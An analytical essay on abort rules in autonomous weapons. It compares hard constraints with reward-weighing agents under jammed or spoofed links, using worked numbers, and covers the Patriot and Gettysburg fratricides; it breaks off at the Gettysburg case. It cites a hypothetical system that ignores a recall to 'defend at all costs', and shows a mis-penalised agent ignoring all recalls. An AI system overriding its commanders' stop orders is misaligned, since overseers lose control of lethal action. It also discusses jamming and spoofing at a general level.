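# Hard abort rules in autonomous weapons when sensors and command signals are unreliable

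## What an abort rule is and what it depends on

An abort rule is an instruction that makes a weapon break off an attack when a stated condition holds. Such rules raise a special difficulty for autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action. One example is the loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until its sensors find something that fits its target description, then dives into it. Law professor Charles Trumbull points out in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that such a munition may strike hours or days after activation, and perhaps miles from where its crew released it.

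Suppose that headquarters learns, during those hours, that the tank column the munition is waiting for has surrendered. The operator orders the munition home, but the radio link is failing, and the receiver picks up only a fragment that could be the recall, noise, or an enemy's forgery. The software contains a rule that forbids an attack after a recall, but the rule does not cover a signal that only might be one. When nobody can be sure that a rigid rule's condition holds, does the rule fail worse than a system that weighs stopping against the value of the mission?

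A hard constraint, or hard abort rule, forbids the weapon to continue once the weapon judges that the abort condition holds, however valuable the mission is. Designers can instead use a reward penalty. They usually give a learning agent a score to maximise, and they can subtract a penalty from that score whenever the agent continues when it should have aborted. A weighing agent compares the expected reward of the mission with the expected penalty, so it will continue if the mission is valuable enough.

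In both designs, the trigger is the condition that should cause the abort. It is a fact about the world, such as that an order to stop has gone out or that a hospital stands in the target area. The weapon has only evidence of the trigger, such as a decoded message or an infrared picture, so it can make two kinds of error. A missed abort occurs when the weapon continues even though the trigger holds, and a false abort occurs when it stops even though the trigger does not hold.

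A hard constraint applies to the weapon's assessment of a situation, so a weapon can obey it perfectly and still do what the rule exists to prevent. Trumbull's article for the Lieber Institute gives the hypothetical example of an uncrewed aircraft that loiters over an area and dives on armoured vehicles. In testing, it recognises 99 percent of them but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If the aircraft also had a hard rule against attacking school buses, it would obey the rule by never diving on anything it had classified as a bus, but it would still attack a tenth of the buses it detected. The number of buses hit depends on how many are in the area. A fleet of these aircraft that meets ten armoured vehicles and ten buses will hit, on average, about ten vehicles and one bus. With the same rule and sensor, a fleet that meets ten armoured vehicles and a hundred buses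 will hit about ten of each.

The designers of a hard rule still have to decide how likely it must be that the object is a bus before the software treats it as one. This probability is the abort threshold, and the system aborts when the probability of the trigger exceeds it. With a threshold of 90 percent, the aircraft will attack many objects that may well be buses, while with a threshold of 1 percent, it will abort for almost any large vehicle. A weighing agent's threshold changes with the value of the mission, whereas engineers set a hard rule's threshold in advance, often without calling it a threshold.

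The law of armed conflict draws a similar distinction between fact and evidence for people. Trumbull explains that the law requires reasonable, good-faith assessments based on the information a commander had or should have had, and does not impose strict liability for every harm to civilians. A commander can therefore be wrong and still act lawfully. That may be tolerable when others can question the commander afterwards, but it is more worrying when the same mistake is in a software rule running in a thousand munitions.

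### From the commander's decision to the weapon's stop

When the trigger for an abort is an order, the order originates at a headquarters and has to reach the weapon. There are five steps between the commander's decision and the weapon stopping, and each can fail.

1. An operator sends the order. With twenty munitions in the air, the operator may address the wrong one.
2. The weapon receives it. Jamming, the blocking of a radio signal so that it does not get through, can prevent this.
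3. The weapon authenticates it, which means checking a code to establish that the order came from its own side. If the code keys at the two ends have fallen out of step, the check will reject a genuine recall.
4. The software interprets it. A program may receive a valid recall and treat it as a lower priority than the mission.
5. The weapon carries it out while stopping is still possible. A missile at 250 metres a second covers half a kilometre in two seconds, and a recall that arrives in those two seconds is of no use.

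If each of the five steps works 95 times in 100, independently of the others, a recall will stop the weapon only about 77 times in 100. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a jammer strong enough to block the recall will probably also block the weapon's acknowledgement. The operator then cannot tell whether to resend the recall or warn the people on the ground.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), an autonomy analyst for the US Joint Staff, treats several of these breaks as reasons for distrust. He mentions jammed command links and program malfunction among the ways an autonomous system may fail to follow orders, but he worries more about authentication. In his worst case, an enemy gets past the authentication step and takes over the weapon. Short of that, the enemy may spoof it by sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. A spoofed recall produces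 a false abort. Hall attributes this vulnerability to machines' lack of common sense and of any general frame of reference for judging faulty data. A pilot can at least notice that a recall is odd. Designers can make the authentication check stricter, which reduces false aborts but increases missed ones, because a stricter check also rejects more genuine recalls that arrive damaged.

Unlike the other steps, interpretation can fail even when the evidence is sound. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) imagine a system with the objective to "defend at all costs". When the situation calms down, commanders recall it, but the system interprets the recall as contradicting its objective and carries on. Colijn and Podar report no experiment, so the scenario shows where the process can fail but not how often it does. The system fails because it weighs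 the recall against its objective, which a program with a properly built hard constraint would not do. Better radios would not help, since the recall had already arrived, but a rigid rule might prevent the failure.

### When the weapon has to perceive the trigger

When the trigger for an abort is a protected building, the weapon must identify the building from its own sensors or stored data, because nobody sends it a message. Someone must first record that the building is protected, and a clinic that opened last week may not be in any register. Planners must then load the record into the weapon, and they may load last month's version. Over the target, the sensor needs a usable view, which smoke can block. The software must then recognise what the sensor shows, but a classifier can mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle. Finally, the weapon must turn away while it still has the height and speed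 to do so, so recognition in the last second of a dive comes too late.

When a recall chain fails, the weapon usually does not receive a real recall order. A perception chain can easily err in both directions, since a classifier may mistake a bus for a tank or a tank for a bus.

The problem gets worse the longer a weapon searches. Trumbull considers a weapon that searches a grid of 100 square miles for 24 hours. By the time it reaches a bridge that the enemy's army was using at launch, the bridge may have gone back to purely civilian use, and a tank may have driven from an open field into a town. The trigger for an abort can therefore arise after the weapon's data was last updated.

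One remedy is to replace a trigger that is hard to perceive with one that is easier. Trumbull proposes flying his imaginary aircraft at night, when buses are unlikely to carry children, and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from every known school, where buses usually park overnight. The aircraft can then avoid buses parked there without recognising them, as long as it knows its own position and the positions of the schools. A position is easier to establish than the identity of a vehicle in the dark, but the weapon now relies on a complete list of schools and on satellite navigation that an enemy can jam or spoof.

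Fielded missiles already use limits of this kind. Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, finds vehicles with a small radar in its nose. According to Army Technology, a trade publication, crews can program it to start searching only after it passes a given point, so that it can fly over friendly troops or a village without looking for targets there. A briefing on the missile to the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists separate distances for starting the search, stopping it, and self-destructing. The self-destruct distance is about as hard as an abort rule can be. But distance flown is a very indirect measure of the danger to civilians, and whether the limit keeps the missile away from them depends on the planner's map.

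### What silence means: command rule and permission rule

When the radio link is failing, the munition receives no signal most of the time. This silence is weak evidence of what the commander wants, because it fits a commander who has not changed his mind as well as one whose recall orders have been jammed. The weapon must do something in the meantime, so its designers have to choose a default action.

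Under a command rule, the weapon continues unless it receives an order to stop, while under a permission rule, it stops unless it holds a current permission to continue. A broken link therefore causes a missed abort under the command rule whenever a recall fails to arrive, and a false abort under the permission rule whenever a permission fails to arrive.

The US Air Force adopted the best-known permission rule for its nuclear bombers in the late 1950s. Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, feared that a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground, so it wanted to get them into the air on the first warning, even though the warning might be false. Under a procedure that the Air Force called "fail-safe", and later "positive control", crews flew towards their targets as far as a set point outside Soviet territory and turned back there unless they had received a coded order to proceed.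 Because they didn't need a recall order, they would turn back after a false alarm even if their radio had failed or headquarters had been destroyed. Commanders could therefore launch the bombers immediately on doubtful evidence and put off the irreversible decision to attack.

Whether turning back is the safe failure depends on which outcome one fears more. For a nuclear bomber, turning back was fairly clearly safer, since a missed abort could start a nuclear war by mistake. But in a real war, an enemy could have sent the bombers home by blocking the coded order. The rule also gave no protection against a false order to proceed, so safety depended heavily on the codes. And it worked only up to the set point. Beyond that point, a crew with a valid order was in effect under a command rule and would carry on if it heard nothing further.

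Armed forces want autonomous weapons largely for places where radio does not work. Hall counts the ability to keep operating with degraded or denied communications among the main advantages of autonomy, and a strict permission rule like the bombers' takes that advantage away. It also gives the enemy an easy defence, because jamming is enough to send the weapon home, whereas under a command rule the enemy must forge a recall that passes authentication.

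The rule's effect depends on how long a permission stays current. If it lasts an hour, a commander's change of mind may take up to an hour to reach a weapon that is out of contact. If it lasts ten seconds, any brief fade in the signal will end the mission. A designer can choose any duration in between, with shorter ones reducing missed aborts but causing more false ones.

### A missile that needs a matching picture

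Permission can come from the weapon's own sensor instead of a radio. Storm Shadow, a British and French cruise missile in service since 2003, appears to work this way. Crews cannot redirect or recall it after launch. Its manufacturer, MBDA, states in the *Storm Shadow datasheet* (2019) that the missile's infrared seeker matches the target image with a stored picture as it approaches. Keith Morey, of the British defence ministry's procurement agency, wrote in a 2005 article on the BiP Solutions website that the missile sheds its nose cone, compares the target area with stored imagery, and repeats the comparison at higher resolution in the dive.

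The UK Defence Journal reports that if the missile cannot locate its target, it diverts to a crash point to prevent collateral damage. Morey does not mention this diversion. The claim rests on press accounts that are very similar and may share a single source, so it is less certain than the image matching, which the manufacturer and the ministry both describe. Some accounts add that the missile diverts only where the risk to bystanders is high. If so, the planners have already done some weighing of that risk for each target before they load the rule.

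The missile aborts here if it has not found its intended target, and the evidence for that is a failed match between the seeker's image and a stored one. A defender can try to cause a failed match. In 2023 Russia's Black Sea Fleet began painting the bows and sterns of its larger warships black. The naval analyst HI Sutton thought the paint was meant to confuse the operators of drone boats. The War Zone's *Crashed Storm Shadow Missile Falls Into Russian Hands* suggested that paint that lowers a ship's infrared signature might also prevent a match, so that the missile would not attack. The article says it is unclear how effective this would be. If it did work, it would cause false aborts cheaply.

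A missile can fail to abort when it should even if no one has tried to deceive its sensors. An image match shows that the missile has found the building in the picture, but not who has moved in since. If families take shelter in a command bunker after planners load its image, the missile will still find a match and strike without breaking its abort rule.

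## A worked example: a recall order over an unreliable link

The munition in the opening example must decide what to do when it hears nothing, or when it receives a recall that an enemy may have forged. Using invented numbers, we can calculate how often the command rule, the permission rule and a weighing agent would go wrong in that position. The numbers illustrate how the policies work and are not estimates of how often real weapons fail.

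Suppose headquarters recalls the munition in 100 of every 1,000 missions. Completing an attack earns a reward R, representing the value of the mission. Striking after a recall also incurs a penalty L, which is 100 unless stated otherwise. Aborting scores zero, with or without a recall.

### The weighing agent's threshold

Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that a recall is in force. If the munition continues, it collects R and has a probability p of paying L, so its expected score is R − pL. If it aborts, it scores zero. The weighing agent therefore aborts when pL is greater than R, or in other words when

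p > R/L

With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 100, the abort threshold is 10 percent.

The same threshold follows from a general result in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that a system choosing between two actions should act when the probability that action is needed exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. Here the loss from a false abort is R, the forgone reward. The loss from a missed abort is L − R, because the munition incurs the penalty L but still collects the reward. The threshold is therefore R/(R + L − R) = R/L.

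Such a system will often act on the less likely possibility. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is probably legitimate. Similarly, a munition with a threshold of 10 percent will abort when the probability of a recall is about 11 percent. The formula also requires L to be larger than R, because if a mission is worth more than the penalty, the threshold is above 100 percent and no evidence will make the agent abort.

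### A clean link

On a clean link, the receiver decodes 98 percent of recalls. It also decodes noise as a recall in 0.1 percent of missions where headquarters has not sent one. In 1,000 missions, the outcomes are as follows:

- Headquarters sends 100 recalls. The munition decodes 98 of them and hears nothing in the other 2 missions.
- In the remaining 900 missions, the munition decodes a false recall 0.9 times on average and hears nothing 899.1 times.

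The munition therefore decodes no recall in 901.1 missions, and a recall is in force in 2 of those (0.2 percent). It decodes a recall in 98.9 missions, and 98 of those recalls are genuine (99.1 percent).

On a good link, the choice between the designs hardly matters. The command rule produces 2 missed aborts and about 1 false abort. A weighing agent makes the same decisions for any reward from 1 to 99, because its threshold then lies between 0.2 and 99.1 percent. A permission rule also does well if headquarters keeps sending permissions and the link delivers 98 percent of them, though it would send the munition home by mistake in 18 of the 900 missions.

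### A jammed link

Now suppose that an enemy jams the link, so that the receiver decodes only 40 percent of recalls. The receiver is silent in 60 of the 100 missions with a recall, and still silent in 899.1 of the others. When it is silent, the probability that a recall was sent is 60/959.1, or 6.3 percent. This is about 28 times the probability on the clean link, although the receiver's output is the same in both cases.

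The command rule continues through silence, so it misses 60 aborts and makes about 1 false abort. The permission rule treats a jammed link as no permission and always aborts, so it misses no aborts but makes 900 false ones. The weighing agent's behaviour depends on the reward, R. At R = 5 its threshold is 5 percent, which is below the 6.3 percent probability of a recall given silence, so it aborts on silence like the permission rule. At R = 10 its threshold is 10 percent, so it continues through silence like the command rule.

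| Policy on the jammed link | Missed aborts per 1,000 | False aborts per 1,000 | Score at R = 5 | Score at R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command rule | 60 | 1 | −1,205 | 3,591 |
| Permission rule | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighing agent | 0 at R = 5; 60 at R = 10 | 900 at R = 5; 1 at R = 10 | 0 | 3,591 |

The scores come from counting completed attacks. Under the command rule, the munition completes 959.1 attacks and incurs 60 penalties of 100 each. At R = 5, the attacks add 4,795.5 to the score and the penalties subtract 6,000, for a net score of about −1,205. At R = 10, the attacks add 9,591 and the penalties stay the same, so the net score is 3,591.

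The weighing agent gets the best available score in both columns, but the people on the ground may see the results differently. When the value of the mission doubles, the agent's strikes after a recall rise from 0 to 60, even though the radio and the enemy are unchanged. The permission rule works the same way whatever the mission is worth, but it leads to 900 abandoned attacks and gives the enemy a reason to jam the link.

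The 6.3 percent also depends on how often headquarters recalls munitions. Elkan derives how a probability should change when this base rate changes but the reliability of the evidence does not. If headquarters recalled 5 percent of missions instead of 10, the chance of a recall given silence on the jammed link would be 3.1 percent, and the agent with a reward of 5 would continue. If it recalled 20 percent, the chance would be 13 percent, and even the agent with a reward of 10 would abort. Recalls are probably most common when a situation is changing quickly, which is also when an estimate from past missions is least reliable.

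The weighing agent must also detect jamming. Suppose it assumes a clean link and puts the probability of a recall after silence at 0.2 percent. With a reward of 5, it will continue, miss 60 aborts and lose 1,205 points instead of scoring zero. A permission rule does not need that estimate, because the munition only has to check whether it holds a current permission.

### A spoofed link

An enemy who wants to protect a target can also forge recalls. Suppose the receiver decodes 98 percent of genuine recalls, as on the clean link, but the enemy gets a false recall accepted in half of the 900 missions where headquarters sent none. The receiver then decodes 98 genuine recalls and 450 false ones, so the probability that a decoded recall is genuine is 98/548, or 17.9 percent.

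Under the command rule, the weapon obeys every recall it receives. It misses 2 of the 100 genuine aborts and makes 450 false ones. A weighing agent with a reward of 20 has a threshold of 20 percent, just above the 17.9 percent chance that a received recall is genuine, so it ignores every recall. It makes no false aborts but misses all 100 genuine ones.

The agent gets a higher score by doing so. It completes 1,000 attacks worth 20 points each, for 20,000 points, and incurs 100 penalties of 100 points each, which leaves 10,000. Under the command rule, it completes 452 attacks, for 9,040 points, and incurs 2 penalties, which leaves 8,840.

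But suppose the designers set the penalty too low, and the true harm of striking after a recall is 1,000. The agent still ignores every recall, because its software sets the penalty at 100.

| Policy on the spoofed link, R = 20 | Missed aborts per 1,000 | False aborts per 1,000 | Total if the harm is 100 | Total if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command rule | 2 | 450 | 8,840 | 7,040 |
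| Weighing agent with L = 100 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | −80,000 |

The agent now loses 100,000 points for its 100 missed aborts, against 20,000 points gained. The command rule loses 2,000 points for its 2 missed aborts, against 9,040 gained. The agent scores 1,160 points more than the command rule if the penalty is right, and 87,040 fewer if the penalty is ten times too low.

How well a permission rule works on this link depends on whether the enemy can also forge permissions. If so, the enemy could keep a munition flying after headquarters had tried to stop it, though an enemy trying to protect its own troops would seldom want to do that.

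### When weighing cannot do worse

No policy with the same evidence can have a higher expected score than the weighing agent. In this example, the munition either receives nothing or decodes a recall, and a policy assigns an action to each case. The total score is the sum of the scores from the two cases, and the weighing agent picks the action with the higher expected score in each. The same reasoning holds for any number of signals. If headquarters transmits permissions, the weighing agent must receive them too, or a permission rule may score higher because it uses better evidence.

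The guarantee covers only the agent's own score, and only if the probabilities and the penalty are correct. Moral philosophers who hold that some killings are absolutely forbidden object to the threshold itself, but a designer who accepts it still has to set L, the penalty for killing soldiers who have surrendered, and has no established value to look up. On the spoofed link, a small error in L can change the agent's behaviour. With a reward of 20, the agent obeys a decoded recall only if L exceeds 20/0.179, or about 112. If the correct penalty is 115 and an engineer enters 100, the munition will ignore all recalls.

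How the reward is counted can have the same effect. In the example, the munition receives its reward even when it strikes after a recall. Arguably it should not, since the commander no longer wanted the attack. The loss from a missed abort would then be the full L, and the threshold would be R/(R + L), or 20/120, which is 16.7 percent. That is below 17.9 percent, so the agent would obey the recalls. Elkan warns about a related mistake, in which designers measure the losses from different outcomes against different baselines. His example is a well-known set of German credit data, whose cost table assigns a cost to rejecting a good customer but none to rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases.

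The command rule also has a drawback if the mission really is valuable. With a reward of 50 and a true penalty of 100, it would score 22,400 on the spoofed link, while an agent that ignored all recalls would score 40,000. But the rule's behaviour stays the same when someone raises the value of a mission, so a commander under pressure cannot switch off the recall by calling the target important.

Errors in the probabilities matter as much as errors in the penalty. A system is calibrated if events it gives a 30 percent probability happen about 30 percent of the time. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that a threshold calculated from the penalties is optimal only for a calibrated system. If the system isn't calibrated, engineers have to correct its probabilities or tune the threshold by trial.

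*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical example. Missing the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the doctor should act when the probability of disease is above one third. This includes a group of patients whose true probability is 40 percent. An overconfident model pushes probabilities away from 50 percent and puts this group at 22.9 percent, below the threshold. Switching to the one-third threshold reduces expected loss by 17.4 percent with a calibrated model, but not at all with the overconfident one.

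The same distortion, which cubes the odds, would be worse on the jammed link, where it would turn a 6.3 percent chance of a recall into 0.03 percent. A weighing agent with a reward of 5 would then continue through silence and miss 60 aborts, even though it applied its formula correctly. Shields, the programs that block an agent's unsafe actions, have the same weakness when they rely on the agent's belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible states of the world.

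### Why authentication helps against spoofing but not jamming

The obvious defence against forged recalls is to make them hard to forge. Many small drones, including those running the open-source autopilot PX4, exchange messages with their ground stations in a format called MAVLink. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that a drone on an unsecured link cannot distinguish its own ground station from an unauthorised sender. Such a sender could command the drone to end its flight by crashing.

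MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes how a drone can reject forged messages. The drone and the ground station share a secret 32-byte key. To sign a message, the sender puts the key, the message and a timestamp through a hash function, a calculation whose result changes unpredictably if any part of the input changes. The sender attaches the first 48 bits of the result as a signature. The drone repeats the calculation and discards the message if its result doesn't match the signature. An enemy without the key has about one chance in 281 trillion of guessing a signature correctly.

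An enemy could instead record a genuine recall and broadcast it again on a later mission. The timestamp prevents this because the drone rejects any message that is older than the last one from the same source on the same link, or more than a minute behind its own clock.

If signing works, the spoofed link performs like the clean one. The probability that a decoded recall is genuine rises from 17.9 to 99.1 percent, so the weighing agent with a reward of 20 obeys it and misses 2 aborts instead of 100. The command rule makes about 1 false abort instead of 450. This depends on the key staying secret, but the drone has to store it on board, and the enemy may recover it if the drone crashes intact. A forged recall would then pass the check, and the weighing agent would treat it as almost certainly genuine.

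Signing recall orders does not help when the link is jammed, because the munition cannot check a message it has not received. Even if signatures eliminated every false recall, a recall would still be in force in 60 of the 960 missions where the munition received nothing, a probability of 6.25 percent instead of 6.26.

Jamming calls for a different remedy. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey of attacks on drones, recommends spread-spectrum techniques such as frequency hopping, in which both radios switch channels in an agreed pattern. A jammer that does not know the pattern must spread its power over all the channels, which leaves less on each. If hopping raised the share of recalls decoded from 40 to 90 percent, the chance that a recall had been sent would be only 1.1 percent after silence, and the weighing agent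 with a reward of 5 could continue.

Signature checking also rejects genuine recalls that arrive with even one damaged bit. MAVLink's documentation lists transmission failure and hostile manipulation among the causes of a badly signed message. A command rule would ignore such a message, while a weighing agent could treat it as weak evidence that a recall may be in force. The agent could then act on some genuine recalls that the rule would reject, but an enemy could also turn the munition back by sending messages without a valid signature.

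The same limits apply to satellite navigation, which a rule to stay 500 feet from every school would depend on. Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, now signs the data its satellites broadcast. EUSPA, which runs the service, cautions in *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Info Note now available* that the signatures help receivers detect spoofing but do not protect against jamming. They do not prevent all spoofing either. A receiver works out its position from the content of the signals and their time of arrival, and berthub.eu's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing, aka Galileo's Authentication Algorithm Part 3* explains that the signatures cover only the content. An enemy can therefore spoof a receiver by recording genuine signals in one place and rebroadcasting them in another.

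A receiver also checks signatures only at intervals, while the autopilot uses the receiver's position several times a second. GPS World's *Signal authentication is not navigation integrity* argues that buyers should therefore specify what a system does between checks and when its evidence expires. The receiver should report the age of its last successful check, and other software should not be able to silently keep using the last good position. For a munition, this amounts to a permission rule for navigation data, and it raises the same difficulty of deciding how long a permission stays current.

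### Voting among detectors

If one detector is not reliable enough, engineers can install several and combine their outputs by vote. Oil platforms and chemical plants do this in their emergency shutdown systems, which detect dangerous conditions such as high pressure or leaking gas and stop the process. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes loss of safety, when the system fails to act, from loss of production, when it shuts the plant down unnecessarily. These correspond to missed and false aborts.

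*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) uses two safety valves on one pipeline to show why guarding against one of the two errors makes the other more likely. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so the system fails to stop it only if both stick open. But either valve can also close by accident, so there are twice as many ways to stop the flow by mistake as with one valve.

The same reasoning applies to detectors that look for a recall or a protected building. Let m be the probability that a detector misses a genuine trigger, and f the probability that it reports a trigger when there is none. If the detectors fail independently, multiplying probabilities gives the error rates. The last two columns of the table assume that m is 10 percent and f is 5 percent, again with 100 genuine triggers in 1,000 missions.

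| Vote needed to abort | Chance of a missed abort | Chance of a false abort | Missed per 1,000 missions | False per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | m | f | 10 | 45 |
| One of two | m² | 2f − f² | 1 | 88 |
| Two of two | 2m − m² | f² | 19 | 2 |
| Two of three | 3m² − 2m³ | 3f² − 2f³ | 3 | 7 |

A one-of-two vote misses the trigger only if both detectors miss it, which has probability m². A two-of-two vote misses it if either detector does. A two-of-three vote misses it if exactly two detectors do, which has probability 3m²(1 − m), or if all three do, which has probability m³, for a total of 3m² − 2m³. Two-of-three voting is popular because it reduces both errors compared with a single detector.

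False shutdowns can reduce safety as well as cost money. Ye points out that operators who stop trusting a system may bypass it, and that each restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. Similarly, a crew whose munitions keep returning for no reason will probably look for a way to disable the abort rule.

Choosing a voting rule also means choosing an abort threshold. With the figures in the table and a recall in 10 percent of missions, the chance that a recall is in force is 2.2 percent if one of the three detectors reports it and 79 percent if two do. A two-of-three rule therefore makes the same decisions as a weighing agent whose threshold lies anywhere between those figures. With a penalty of 100, the two agree for any mission worth between 3 and 79.

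All these calculations assume that detectors fail independently, but detectors in the same weapon rarely do. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, list factors that make several components vulnerable to the same cause of failure, including shared design, software, environment and location. Engineers often represent this with a factor β, the fraction of a detector's failures that affect all the detectors at once. A standard checklist for industrial sensors gives β values between 1 and 10 percent.

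For failures that stay hidden until the next test, Rausand and Lundteigen give these approximate probabilities that the system will not act when needed, where λ is the rate of such failures and τ is the time between tests:

- One of two: ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2
- Two of three: ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2

The last term is the same in both formulas, so changing the vote does not affect shared failures. Ye's formulas for false shutdowns contain a similar shared term whenever the vote requires at least two detectors, and that term usually outweighs the rest. Shared causes matter most when the individual detectors are good. Two independent detectors that each miss 1 percent of triggers would both miss 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, both will miss about 11 in 10,000.

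A jammer is a shared cause with a β close to 1. If three receivers each missed 60 percent of recalls independently, all three would miss the same recall only 21.6 percent of the time. But a jammer that drowns out one receiver on a small munition will drown out the others, so the munition still misses about 60 of its 100 recalls under any voting rule. Likewise, if one receiver accepts a forged recall, the other two will too.

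A weighing agent can make matters worse by counting the same evidence three times. Elkan notes that classifiers that assume independent evidence tend to produce probabilities that are too extreme. If the agent treats the silence of three jammed receivers as three separate pieces of evidence, it will put the chance of a recall at 2.4 percent, when the true figure is still 6.3 percent. With a reward of 5, it will then continue, whereas with one receiver it would have correctly aborted.

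## Friendly aircraft taken for missiles: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Armed forces forbid their air defence crews to fire on aircraft they know to be friendly, however valuable the mission. But a crew in a control room sees only a symbol on a screen, so it can obey the rule only if the symbol is correct. In 2003 and 2024, American crews fired on friendly aircraft that they mistook for enemy missiles.

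The usual way to recognise a friendly aircraft is identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ground or on a ship sends a coded radio query, and a transponder in the aircraft replies. Among the system's modes, Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code, while Mode 4 and its replacement, Mode 5, use encryption. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A missile never replies, but neither does a friendly aircraft whose transponder has lost power or carries the wrong codes. Even a correct reply does not help if the interrogator is faulty or the operator's screen does not show it.

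A crew that fires on anything threatening that does not reply is following a command rule, and a dead transponder has the same effect as a jammed link.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet when a missile from a US Army Patriot battery hit it and killed both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system of radars and interceptor missiles, used in Iraq mainly to stop ballistic missiles.

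The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, apparently coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. An IFF query brought no reply, and they fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that they had complied with their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, also said the battery was following its self-defence rules when it misidentified the aircraft.

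The crew did not knowingly break the ban on firing at friendly aircraft, because Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many kinds available worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

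The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for displaying the symbol, so once it appeared, the crew learned little from seeing that the aircraft had not replied.

The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 successfully before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The navigator had checked the IFF switches at the right times, and they were set correctly. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could not use it because they did not know theirs had failed.

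All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The codes might not have saved this aircraft, however, since a power failure might well have disabled Mode 1 too.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board suspected that this had made it harder to obtain the codes. It also thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had seen more of the air traffic.

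Finally, the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18 and the number of friendly flights

In April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White. Much less is public about this case. The main official source is a report by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, and the full version is secret. The unclassified summary says that Patriot units fired on two coalition aircraft, one classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was the one classified as an anti-radiation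 missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The summary does not explain how a fighter was mistaken for a ballistic missile, or say how long the crew had to decide.

In a third incident, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. According to Fox News, the battery had mistakenly tracked his aircraft first.

The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over Iraq in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, and the 60 or so Patriot units deployed had perhaps millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but the two aircraft it shot down made up almost a fifth of the eleven targets when counted with the nine missiles. Trumbull's example of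 the school buses raised the same problem.

The board said that Patriot's operating procedures, displays and software were poorly suited to these conditions. The system was largely automatic and operators had learned to trust the software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. The board judged eight of Patriot's nine engagements against missiles to be successes and the ninth a probable success. A system that reacted more slowly or required more evidence before firing would have been safer for the Tornado, but it might have let a missile through.

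SpaceNews read the summary as a finding that Patriot had too much autonomy. The board did recommend more operator involvement and control, but the Tornado case shows that a human decision is not enough. That crew made the final decision and still fired, because they had little information that could have contradicted what the screen showed. The board addressed this lack of information more directly by recommending that the services repair Mode 4, share radar tracks between units and give returning aircraft safe corridors. It was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

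The British changes aimed to make crews and controllers notice a transponder that wasn't responding before it put the aircraft in danger. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations.

### Gettysburg, minute by minute

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the US aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group, which had recently entered the Red Sea. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, had been attacking ships there with drones and missiles. On 22 December, Gettysburg's crew fired two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s as they came in to land.

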